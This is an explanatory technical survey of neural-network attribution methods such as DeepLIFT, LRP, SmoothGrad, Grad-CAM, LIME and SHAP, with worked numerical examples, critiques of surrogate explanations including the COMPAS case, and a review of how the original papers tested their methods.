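The shortcut has a cost. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance, and a loan example shows why. Suppose a bank scores applicants by taking income, subtracting 1 and then debts, and replacing any negative result with 0. It could program this in one step or in two:

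- ReLU(income − 1 − debts)
- ReLU(ReLU(income − 1) − debts)

As long as income and debts are not negative, the two formulas agree. For an applicant with an income of 3 and debts of 1, both give a score of 1, and for a reference applicant with 0 and 0, both give 0. Integrated gradients attributes 1.5 to income and −0.5 to debts for both formulas. The Rescale rule gives the same answer for the one-step formula but 2 and −1 for the two-step formula, so the applicant's explanation would depend on how a programmer had arranged the subtraction. This example contradicts a table by Sarpong and Commey that lists the Rescale rule as implementation-invariant.

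### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from 2015, treats the class score as a quantity to hand back through the network. The output unit starts with a "relevance" equal to the score. Each unit then divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one supplied. If zᵢⱼ is the value of unit i times the weight of its connection to unit j, the basic rule is

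Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ.

A unit with a relevance of 0.6 that received 3 from one input and 1 from another passes 0.45 back to the first and 0.15 to the second. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' relevances add up to the score. The rule resembles Garson's, but LRP keeps the signs and includes the units' actual values, so each photograph gets its own map.

The basic rule becomes unstable when inputs nearly cancel. If a unit receives 3 and −2.9, the sum is 0.1, and the rule passes back 30 times the unit's relevance to one input and −29 times to the other. The ε-rule reduces this instability by adding a small number ε to the denominator. With ε = 0.1, the shares fall to 15 and −14.5, but they now add up to only half the unit's relevance. Another remedy, the γ-rule, gives extra weight to positive contributions. Sarpong and Commey describe a common practice of using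 different rules in different layers.

An LRP map is thus one possible division of the whole score among the pixels, determined by the rules the user chooses. Unlike DeepLIFT, LRP needs no reference image.

LRP's ε-rule fails on Sundararajan and colleagues' own example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), although they grouped LRP with DeepLIFT as methods that deal with saturation. At x = 2 the ReLU outputs 0, so the function's output comes entirely from the constant 1. The ReLU therefore gets no relevance, and neither does x.

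### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad (2017) addresses the noise in gradient maps. Because the slopes of a deep network can change abruptly between nearly identical photographs, plain gradient maps often look speckled. SmoothGrad makes many copies of the photograph, adds different random noise to each, and averages the gradient maps. In Sarpong and Commey's notation, the attribution of feature i is

SGᵢ(x) = E[ |∂f(x + ε)/∂xᵢ| ],

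where E stands for the average over the noise ε, which is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

The user has to choose σ, the number of copies, and whether to drop the slopes' signs before averaging. If a pixel's slope is 3 in half the copies and −3 in the other half, its average is 3 without signs and 0 with them. Sarpong and Commey show that averaging with signs gives the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose output is the original model's average output over the noisy copies. Averaging without signs does not give the gradient of any smoothed model.

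SmoothGrad therefore measures the average slope of the score in a neighbourhood of the photograph, and σ sets the size of that neighbourhood. This only slightly reduces the saturation problem. In the example at x = 2, the slope is 1 only when the noise pushes x below 1. That happens in about 16% of copies when σ = 1, giving an attribution of 0.16, and in about 2% when σ = 0.5, giving 0.02. A larger σ would bring the attribution closer to the slope of the rising part, but the copies would look less like the photograph.

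### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

The methods so far give a number to every pixel. Class activation mapping, or CAM (2016), instead gives one to each position in the last convolutional layer, whose feature maps still show roughly where things are in the photograph. It works on networks that average each of these maps into one number and compute the class score as a weighted sum of the averages.

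Write Aᵏᵢⱼ for the value of feature map k in cell (i, j), wₖ for that feature map's weight in the class score, and Z for the number of cells. Apart from a constant, the score is

S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ, where Mᵢⱼ = Σₖ wₖ Aᵏᵢⱼ.

The grid M is the CAM map. If a cell has values of 3 and 1 in two feature maps with weights 2 and −1, its entry is 6 − 1 = 5. The average of all the entries equals the class score, so each entry shows how much its cell adds to that score. The map accounts exactly for the network's last step, but not for the layers that produced the feature maps.

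Many networks don't end in this way and have no such weights wₖ. Grad-CAM, which followed in 2016, replaces each weight with an average slope:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, and the map is ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ).

In a network that CAM can handle, every slope in feature map k equals wₖ/Z, so αₖ is also wₖ/Z. Grad-CAM's map is then the CAM map divided by Z, with negative entries set to zero.

Grad-CAM's maps are coarse because the last feature maps have so few cells. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels shrinks to a 6 by 6 grid after the last convolutional and pooling layers. A map made from that grid has 36 numbers, and enlarging it to cover the photograph spreads each number over a square about 37 pixels wide. This enlargement produces the smooth patches in a Grad-CAM picture. Each cell also depends on a wider area of the photograph than the square it covers, so the edges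 of a bright patch mean little.

Averaging the slopes can cause a different error. Suppose a feature map has two cells with values 2 and 0.5, and the score is the first value minus the second, or 1.5. The slopes are 1 and −1. Their average is 0, so Grad-CAM produces a blank map even though the whole score comes from these cells. A variant called HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own slope and gets 2 and −0.5, which add up to the score.

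A Grad-CAM user chooses the class and the layer. An earlier layer has a finer grid, but more of the network's computation lies between it and the score, so average slopes summarize its effect on the score less reliably. The final ReLU hides any region that counted against the class.

### How the methods are related

Although these methods grew out of different ideas, later theoretical work found that several of them are nearly the same calculation. Deng and colleagues write gradient × input, integrated gradients, LRP with the ε-rule and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule all in one form:

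attribution of feature i = (modified slope) × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ).

They define the slope differently. DeepLIFT uses the ratio of changes given above. LRP uses a unit's output divided by its input, ReLU(z)/z, which is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z. That is the ordinary slope of a ReLU, so in ReLU networks LRP with the ε-rule gives the same map as gradient × input, provided ε is negligible. This is also why both give 0 in the saturated example.

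Deng and colleagues state this equivalence for all ReLU networks, while Sarpong and Commey state it only for networks without biases, the constants that units add to their weighted sums. The difference seems to come from how they write the LRP rule. For the model ReLU(2x + 1) at x = 1, the output is 3 and gradient × input is 2. If the denominator of the LRP rule includes the bias, x gets a relevance of 2 and the bias gets the remaining 1. If the denominator leaves the bias out, as in Sarpong and Commey's version, x gets all 3. Anyone comparing two LRP programs would need to know which version each uses.

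In a ReLU network without biases, integrated gradients with a black reference gives the same map as gradient × input. Doubling the input of such a network doubles its raw scores, so the gradient is the same everywhere on the line from the black image to the photograph, and averaging hundreds of gradients gives the same result as computing one. Integrated gradients has an advantage only when biases or other features make the gradient vary along that line.

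Deng and colleagues propose a broader scheme that covers 14 methods, including Grad-CAM. It splits the model's output into effects of single features and joint effects of several features, and describes each method by how it distributes these effects among the features. For example, the model f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), has only a joint effect, of size 1. Integrated gradients assigns half of this effect to each feature. Gradient × input assigns all of it to each feature, so its attributions add up to 2, although the output has changed by only 1.

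Deng and colleagues then check the methods against three principles for distributing these effects. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT satisfy them, but gradient × input, LRP and Grad-CAM do not. The failure of gradient × input is a good reason to distrust its totals in a network with strong joint effects. Satisfying the principles is weaker evidence in a method's favour, because they don't specify the reference input, and a poor reference can make a complete and correctly distributed attribution useless. Deng and colleagues caution that a method can fit many theoretical frameworks without being faithful in practice.

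Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions. They trace many disagreements between methods to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, the reference input, the path, the way of disturbing the input, and the rule for passing relevance back. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means identical rankings). They argue that researchers can learn little about the model from such a figure unless the methods share these choices, and they ask researchers to report the choices with every heatmap.

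## How do occlusion, LIME and SHAP explain a model from its outputs alone?

Occlusion, LIME and the general form of SHAP need only a model's outputs. Like TREPAN and Štrumbelj and Kononenko's Shapley method before them, they change the input, run the model again and compare the results. Gradient methods work only if the user can compute slopes inside the model, and a bank that rents its credit model from another company may only be able to submit applications and read the scores. Slopes are also useless for a model made of decision trees, because its output jumps at each threshold and stays flat in between.

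### Covering part of a photograph

Besides using a deconvnet to draw what excited single units, Zeiler and Fergus asked whether their classifier recognised the object in a photograph or relied on its surroundings. They covered part of the photograph with a grey square, ran the classifier, and recorded the probability of the correct class. They then moved the square and repeated the test until they had a map of the whole picture. The attribution of a patch p is

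f(x) − f(x with p covered).

If covering a patch lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, the patch gets 0.6.

In one of their three examples, a picture of a Pomeranian, the probability of the right answer dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the classifier's top answer became "tennis ball", for the ball that was still visible. In another, a picture of a car, the most active feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel. What the most active feature map responds to can therefore be a poor guide to what the prediction depends on.

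An occlusion map is easy to interpret, but the user has to choose the square's size and colour and run the classifier once for each position. Like Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko's 2008 method, occlusion can also miss redundant evidence. If an image shows two greyhounds, for example, covering one may barely lower the score because the other is still visible.

### LIME step by step

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, removes many parts of the input at once, in random combinations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a procedure with five steps:

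1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, which they call interpretable features. In a text these are words. In a photograph they are superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Make new inputs by switching off random parts. A list z′ of ones and zeros records which parts are on, and z is the resulting text or photograph, with words deleted or superpixels greyed out.
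3. Run the model on each z and record f(z).
4. Give each z a weight for its closeness to the original input x. The formula is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
5. Fit a weighted sum of a few parts to the recorded outputs. The coefficients of this sum are the explanation.

The result is a local surrogate model, which Ribeiro and colleagues define as the solution of

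ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)].

G is a family of simple models, Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, and L measures how badly g imitates f near x:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))².

Suppose the model returns 0.9 for some altered text and the surrogate returns 0.7, giving a squared error of 0.04. This error adds 0.02 to the total if the text has a weight of 0.5, but only 0.0004 if the weight is 0.01. The surrogate's fit therefore depends mostly on the samples near the original text, which have larger weights.

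In the paper, the penalty is infinite for any sum with more than K parts, where K is small enough for the user to take in at a glance. Finding the best K parts exactly would take too long, so LIME selects them with the Lasso, a regression technique that sets small coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by ordinary least squares. With 5,000 samples, explaining one prediction of a random forest, here a model combining 1,000 decision trees, took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of the Inception image classifier took about ten minutes.

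The LIME paper gives the example of a classifier that separates messages about Christianity from messages about atheism and is right on 94% of held-out messages. For one message, LIME listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the most influential words, although they have nothing to do with either subject. The training data support this explanation. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism, so the word was useful for predicting the label.

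Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits of LIME. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of superpixels can explain why, because the tone covers the whole picture. If the model is strongly non-linear even close to x, there may be no weighted sum that matches it faithfully. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits the samples and reporting the result to the user.

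### Sampling and neighbourhood width

Because LIME samples at random, two runs on the same prediction can give different explanations. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) measured how often this happens in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* They made artificial data with eight features. A decision tree used the first three features to sort the data into six groups, and within each group three features determined the label. They trained a random forest on the data, took one case from each group, ran LIME 100 times on each case, and recorded the top three features from each run.

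Different runs of LIME often selected different features. In several groups, LIME mostly picked the features that defined the groups and missed those that determined the label within the group. When Zhang and colleagues made the sampling ten times narrower for one such case, LIME found the three local features.

They compared LIME's answers with the rule behind the data, not with what the forest had learned, so the forest may never have used some of the features LIME missed. That can't be the explanation in the one case where LIME found the features with narrower sampling, since it could hardly have found features the forest ignored. The group-defining features do matter over a larger region, so the answer from wider sampling was not exactly wrong. But someone who thinks the explanation describes one applicant's immediate neighbourhood would not know that it reflects a larger region.

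Neighbourhood width can cause stranger errors in tabular data. LIME divides each feature's range into quartiles, and its on/off feature records whether a sample falls in the same quartile as the case being explained. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, applied a slightly simplified version of LIME to f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight further features that the function ignores. At a width of 1, the first two features had coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, and the others were roughly zero. LIME identified the right features but made the first look almost three times as important as the second, although their slopes are equally steep. At a width of 0.53, the second feature's coefficient dropped to zero.

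The coefficient can disappear because LIME groups a feature's values into quartiles. For a linear model, the coefficient equals the feature's slope multiplied by the difference between the feature's average value inside the quartile and its average outside, both weighted by closeness. Suppose the samples in an applicant's income quartile average €30,000. The samples outside include poorer and richer people, and at some widths they may also average €30,000. LIME then gives income a coefficient of zero, even if income is the only feature the bank's model uses.

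More sampling solves only part of this. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that for linear models the coefficients settle close to values calculable in advance, so with enough samples the explanation stops changing from run to run. Others have proposed variants designed for stability, including S-LIME and *GLIME* (2023). But the coefficients settle on different values for different widths, and Garreau and von Luxburg knew of no well-founded rule for choosing the width.

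Later theoretical results on LIME are mixed. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved that, for linear functions, the default implementation gives coefficients proportional to the true ones and ignores unused features. For models that divide the inputs into boxes, as decision trees do, they found artefacts that can mislead the user. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) proves that the explanations are meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees. According to *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021), when a model is smooth, LIME's coefficient for a superpixel is close to the sum of the integrated gradients of its pixels, so the two methods should roughly agree.

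### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value avoids having to choose a neighbourhood width by averaging each feature's effect on the output over every order in which the features could become known. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) use the example of a sickness score that is 0 without symptoms, 5 with fever or cough alone, and 2 with both. If fever comes first, it adds 5 and cough then takes away 3. If cough comes first, it adds 5 and fever takes away 3. Each symptom's average is (5 − 3) / 2 = 1, and the two averages add up to the score of 2.

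For M features in total, let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The second bracket is what feature i adds once the features in S are known. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly those features come before i.

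Lundberg and Lee observed that LIME, DeepLIFT, LRP and three older Shapley methods all explain a prediction with a sum of the same form,

g(z′) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ z′ᵢ,

where z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. They called such methods additive and asked for three properties:

- Local accuracy means that with all features present, the sum equals the model's output f(x).
- Missingness means that a feature absent from the original input gets zero.
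- Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever else is known, the feature's attribution does not fall.

The Shapley values are the only additive explanation with all three properties. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed them, under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), as a common measure that the other methods approximate. The proof applies only after someone has decided what it means for a feature to be absent, and much of the later criticism concerns that decision.

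For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Suppose the bank's model multiplies missed payments by −0.05. If the average applicant has missed 0.4 payments and this one has missed 2, the attribution is −0.05 × (2 − 0.4) = −0.08. For most other models, the formula requires 2ᴹ values of v, which is about a million for 20 features.

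### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP estimates these values with a LIME-style regression. It drops the complexity penalty and replaces LIME's closeness weights. An input with k of its M features switched on gets the weight

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)],

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from M. With four features, every input with one or three features on has a weight of 3 / (4 × 1 × 3) = 1/4, and every input with two on has 3 / (6 × 2 × 2) = 1/8. LIME gives the most weight to inputs with nearly everything switched on, whereas KernelSHAP gives as much to inputs with nearly everything off.

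For k = 0 and k = M the formula divides by zero, so the weight is infinite. In practice the program requires the sum to match the model exactly at these two points, which means φ₀ = v(∅) and φ₀ + Σφᵢ = f(x). Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression over all 2ᴹ inputs with these weights returns exactly the Shapley values. LIME's own weights do not, so its explanations can lack local accuracy or consistency.

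When a model has many features, users run KernelSHAP on a sample of the inputs, which brings back some of LIME's random variation. For tree models, Sarpong and Commey describe TreeSHAP, a later algorithm that uses the trees' structure to compute exact Shapley values quickly, but it needs access to the trees and not just their outputs.

### The same prediction under every method

Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a high income or a guarantor. Its decision is f = x₁ OR x₂, where x₁ = 1 means a high income and x₂ = 1 means a guarantor. An applicant has both, so the input is (1, 1). The reference input is (0, 0).

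The gradient methods need a function that is also defined between 0 and 1. One such function, x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, is smooth and agrees with OR at all four combinations. Its slope with respect to x₁ is 1 − x₂, which is 0 at (1, 1). Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), that slope falls steadily from 1 to 0, so integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 0.5.

| Method | Income | Guarantor | What each number measures |
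|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | Fall in the output when only this feature is removed |
| Shapley values, KernelSHAP | 0.5 | 0.5 | Average rise when this feature is added, over both orders |
| Linear fit, four points weighted equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | Average effect of this feature, with the other on or off |
| Linear fit, LIME weights with σ = 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | The same effect, giving more weight to cases where the other is on |
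| Gradient of the smooth version | 0 | 0 | Effect of a very small change at (1, 1) |
| Integrated gradients of the smooth version | 0.5 | 0.5 | Effect accumulated on the straight line from (0, 0) |

All these numbers are correct. An applicant who wants to know whether she can release her guarantor should look at the occlusion result, since the bank would still approve her, and the Shapley values would mislead her about this. The Shapley values are better for measuring how much each feature contributed to her approval, compared with an applicant who has neither. Sarpong and Commey note that occlusion uses a single term of the Shapley sum, the one in which every other feature is already known.

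The equally weighted fit has an intercept of 0.25, so it returns 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.25 for this applicant, while the bank's function returns 1. KernelSHAP's intercept is 0, so its sum is exact for her and for the reference applicant. But for someone with only a guarantor, the sum is 0.5, while the function returns 1. KernelSHAP's coefficients divide up the change in output between the reference applicant and this one, and a reader who uses them to predict other cases will often be wrong.

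The LIME row assumes that D² is the number of features switched off. Income has an effect of 1 without a guarantor and 0 with one, and LIME takes a weighted average of the two. At σ = 0.5, the neighbourhood is narrow and nearly all the weight falls on inputs where the guarantor is still present, so the coefficient is only 0.02, close to the occlusion value. At σ = 2, it is 0.44, close to the Shapley value. Users therefore need to know σ to tell which of these a LIME explanation resembles.

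The gradient results depend on how the function behaves between the four real cases. The function x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂² also matches OR in all four, but its gradient at (1, 1) is 0 for income and −1 for the guarantor. Integrated gradients gives 2/3 for income and 1/3 for the guarantor. The bank's decisions are the same under both functions, so the results from occlusion, KernelSHAP and the linear fits don't change.

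### What replaces a missing feature?

Few models accept an input with a missing value, so removing a feature means replacing its value with another. Zeiler and Fergus covered part of the image with a grey square. For LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues also greyed out superpixels, though Lundberg and Lee describe the method as filling them with the average of neighbouring pixels. Ordinary photographs rarely show a grey square on a dog's face, so when a classifier trained on them gives a lower score, part of the drop may come from the square itself rather than from hiding the face.

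The choice of replacement for a missing input can change Shapley values considerably. With (0, 0) as the reference, each input to OR(1, 1) gets a value of 0.5. Štrumbelj and Kononenko got 1/8 for each because they treated an unknown input as equally likely to be 0 or 1.

Correlated features make the choice harder. Imagine a model that returns 1 for a high income, 0 for a low one, and ignores postcode. Half the applicants have high incomes, and all of those, but nobody else, live in one postcode. There are two common ways to explain the score of a high earner:

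- The interventional approach fills in unknown features at random, without regard to the known ones. Income gets the whole rise from the average of 0.5 to 1, and postcode gets 0.
- The conditional approach fills them in with values that fit the known ones. Knowing the postcode now reveals the income, so each gets 0.25.

The conditional approach gives credit to a feature that the model never uses. The interventional approach avoids this by running the model on people who do not exist, such as high earners in the wrong postcode, but the training data didn't determine how the model should treat them. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional approach for nearly all uses, while Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional one in risk management because the interventional one relies on these unrealistic inputs. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*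 (2025) uses different names, calling filling in at random the "random baseline" and reserving "interventional" for samples that follow the causal structure of the data.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, then assumed independent features to simplify the calculation. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) notes that the popular KernelSHAP algorithm therefore approximates the interventional values. When features are correlated, these differ from the values in the definition.

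Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argued that these choices give such different results that they make the uniqueness theorem "meaningless". This seems too strong, because the theorem still fixes the answer once the user has chosen a replacement rule. But the theorem is no reason to trust one set of SHAP values over another that used a different rule. Their proposal, Baseline Shapley, takes every replacement from a single reference input and has its own uniqueness proof, but the user still has to pick that input.

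Another response is to learn the replacement values from the model. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) tested this on synthetic functions whose correct Shapley values were known from their structure. In one example, the learned replacements gave correct values, while the alternatives all gave one variable the wrong sign. The corresponding structure isn't known for real networks, so the test is better evidence that the choice of replacement matters than of which replacement to use in practice. Someone who controls the model can also deliberately make attribution methods give misleading results.

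### Must a surrogate be wrong somewhere?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that any simpler surrogate must be wrong for some inputs, because only the original model is completely faithful to itself. A surrogate that agrees with the model on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%, and she argues that a user who cannot tell which cases those are cannot trust the explanation or the model.

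The 90% figure is less informative than it seems, because anyone who can query the model can check whether it and the surrogate agree on the case in question. Even when they agree, the explanation may be wrong, as Rudin herself points out, since two models can give the same answer using different features.

Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so COMPAS could have produced the same scores without using race directly. The same objection applies to a study by Zhang and colleagues, who trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS and ran LIME 50 times on each of two high-risk defendants.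 LIME consistently selected race and age, along with criminal history and time in jail, and the researchers concluded that COMPAS probably uses demographic features too. The consistent selection is good evidence that the forest used race, but the forest may have used it as a stand-in for something else that COMPAS uses.

This confusion arises mainly when the surrogate learns from real cases, in which the features vary together. LIME and KernelSHAP change features separately when applied directly to the model being explained. If COMPAS ignored race, switching race alone would leave its score unchanged, and the coefficient for race would be close to zero. Neither ProPublica nor Zhang and colleagues could run that test, because they had only the scores. Changing features separately also produces the unrealistic inputs described above.

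Ribeiro and colleagues accepted that an explanation can rarely be completely faithful, and claimed only that LIME's surrogates behave like the model near the input being explained. That claim is narrower than the one Rudin attacks, but it can also fail. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, even for a linear model, the surrogate's prediction at that input generally has an error that more samples do not remove. KernelSHAP's surrogate matches the model's prediction at that input by construction.

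Rudin would call such outputs "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. The name fits ProPublica's model well, but is less apt for a direct test such as occlusion, which measures how a model responds to a change in its input and not just how its past predictions vary with the data.

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin would rather replace the complex model with an interpretable one. A three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, and anyone can read it. Rudin writes that she has worked on many high-stakes problems in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, and has not yet found one that required an uninterpretable model. This is one researcher's experience, largely with tables of meaningful features. She concedes that interpretability is much harder to define for images, which researchers most often used to demonstrate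 saliency maps.

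## How did the original papers test their methods?

The papers that introduced these methods offered five kinds of evidence: pictures, tasks borrowed from computer vision, axioms, toy data and experiments with people. Most papers relied on one or two. The LIME and Grad-CAM papers reported the most testing, although much of it measured something other than faithfulness.

### Pictures

Simonyan and colleagues drew their example photographs at random from the test set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. This was good practice, because readers otherwise can't know how many bad maps the researchers left out. But readers can still judge only whether a map is plausible, that is, whether it covers the object.

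Zeiler and Fergus demonstrated occlusion on three photographs and also used it to check their deconvnet. When the grey square covered the part of a photograph that appeared in the deconvnet's picture of a feature map, activity in that feature map dropped sharply. This was a real test of faithfulness, because it compared a picture with the network's behaviour. However, they checked only one feature map in each of the three photographs, and took the result as validating all their other deconvnet pictures.

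Zeiler and Fergus also used pictures of an earlier network to improve its design. After seeing artefacts and missing detail in the pictures of its first two layers, they shrank the first layer's filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7, moved them across the image in smaller steps, and got a more accurate classifier. This is good evidence that looking inside a network can help its designers, but weak evidence for the deconvnet's pictures of deeper layers, because the faults were in the first two layers and anyone can draw first-layer filters without a deconvnet.

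Their one numerical test in this part of the paper used five photographs of dogs. They masked the same part of each face, such as the left eye, and measured how consistently the network's internal values changed. In the fifth layer, the inconsistency score was 0.067 to 0.079 for eyes and noses and 0.107 for random parts. This suggests that the network matches facial parts across dogs, but the test did not check whether any explanation of the network is right.

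The paper that introduced guided backpropagation was mainly about image classification, and Springenberg and colleagues tested their classifiers much more rigorously than their explanation method. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, they compared twelve networks, tried four learning rates for each, and reported a best error of 9.08%, against 9.69% for the best earlier network under the same conditions. To test guided backpropagation, they put its maps next to those of the plain gradient and the deconvnet and judged theirs "cleaner". Their network had no max-pooling until they added it after training, which might have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage. They therefore repeated the comparison on a network trained with max-pooling, but again judged the maps by eye. A clean map is poor evidence that the explanation is right, since a method that roughly reconstructs the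 photograph will produce one whatever the network relied on.

The SmoothGrad paper also relied on side-by-side pictures. It looked at whether the highlights lay on the object, and whether the maps for two objects in the same photograph differed. The second criterion is better, because identical maps for "dog" and "cat" can't explain why the two scores differ.

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, which introduced LRP, included failures among its pictures, as few of the other papers did. It also interpreted surprising maps with some care. When a map for "cat" highlighted the road under the animal, the paper noted that the road had a colour and texture similar to the cat's fur. When maps for "toilet paper" looked unconvincing, it pointed out that the classifier's own scores for that category were low, and said that a weak classifier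 should be expected to give poor maps. Each of these interpretations may be correct, but because good-looking maps were counted as evidence for the method while bad-looking ones were blamed on the classifier, it is hard to see which photograph could have shown that LRP was wrong.

### Tasks borrowed from computer vision

A localisation test scores a saliency map by its overlap with the object a person has marked in the image. Computer vision researchers already had large sets of photographs marked this way, because they wanted programs that could find objects. Using these photographs, they could score saliency maps, and others could try to improve on the scores.

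Simonyan and colleagues entered the ImageNet localisation contest of 2013, which required a category label and a box around the object. They turned each map into a box in several steps:

1. They took the pixels in the top 5% of saliency as samples of the object's colours, and those in the bottom 30% as samples of the background's.
2. A standard segmentation program used these samples to divide the whole photograph into object and background.
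3. They drew a box around the largest connected piece of object.

They repeated this for the classifier's five most likely categories, and 46.4% of the test photographs had no correct answer among the five. The winner's error was 29.9%, but it had trained on marked boxes, whereas Simonyan and colleagues had trained their classifier only on category labels. Their own 2012 entry, which also used boxes in training, had an error of 50.0%. So the maps clearly contained information about where objects were, but the segmentation program also contributed to the result. Simonyan and colleagues added the program because a map might highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, and the program could use colour to find the rest.

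Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced a simpler test, the pointing game. The tester names an object that is present in the photograph, makes the map for that category, and finds the map's highest point. If the point lies on a marked object of that category, the map scores a hit, and otherwise a miss. The accuracy is

hits / (hits + misses).

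The game needs no segmentation program and no choice of threshold. It also ignores everything in the map except one point.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, used both tests. To get the boxes, they kept every part of the map above 15% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece. They compared four methods on ImageNet photographs, giving each method one guess. The last column of the table below follows from the other two.

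| Method | Wrong label or wrong box | Wrong label | Share of correctly labelled photographs with a correct box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map with segmentation | 61.1% | 30.4% | 56% |
| Excitation backprop (contrastive version) | 70.9% | 30.4% | 42% |
| Grad-CAM | 56.5% | 30.4% | 62% |
| CAM | 57.2% | 33.4% | 64% |

With one guess, Grad-CAM had the lowest total error, but CAM found the object slightly more often when the label was right. CAM's total error was higher because it required a modified network that classified less accurately. That is a good practical reason to prefer Grad-CAM, but it doesn't show that Grad-CAM's maps locate objects better. With five guesses, CAM also had the lower total error, 45.1% against 46.4%, so the paper's claim to outperform all existing approaches at this task is too strong.

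Selvaraju and colleagues modified the pointing game to penalize methods for highlighting objects that are not there. They made maps for a classifier's five most likely categories and let each method reject a category if the map's highest value fell below a threshold. Correctly rejecting an absent object counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.6% and excitation backprop 60.3%. Zhang and colleagues had reported that excitation backprop located objects better than earlier gradient methods, but in the table above it did worse than a gradient map with segmentation. A method's rank evidently depends a good deal on how the tester turns its map into an answer.

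Both tests have a deeper problem as evidence about explanations, because the correct answer depends only on the photograph. A rule that always pointed to the centre of the picture, without using any model, would score a hit in the pointing game whenever the object was there. The tests also reward a map for finding the object even if the model relied on something else, as with the dog on grass.

Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on about 18,000 tags, and its map for "father" concentrated mostly on the child in the photograph. They reasonably concluded that the classifier's prediction of "father" might depend strongly on a child being present. The pointing game would have counted a point on the child as a miss. They wrote that their goal went beyond explaining a classifier's decision and that they wanted maps that were good at finding objects. The pointing game suits that goal, but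 it became questionable evidence when others used it to support explanations.

The LRP researchers had seen the difficulty in 2015 and declined to score their maps against outlines of objects. Their reason came from handwritten digits, where a 4 differs from a 9 partly in the blank gap at the top. LRP gave those blank pixels strong positive relevance, and scoring against an outline of the ink would count them as errors. They added that photographs raise the same issue, since sky can be evidence for an aeroplane.

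One of Selvaraju and colleagues' demonstrations shows that a map can locate an object without explaining the classifier's decision. They added faint noise to a photograph of a dog and a cat until the classifier gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the dog's breed, almost zero. Grad-CAM's maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the right animals, and Selvaraju and colleagues presented this as robustness. The maps could well be faithful, since the noise may have raised the airliner score without removing the evidence for a dog. But the maps for the two animals don't show what produced "airliner", which someone investigating the error would want to know.

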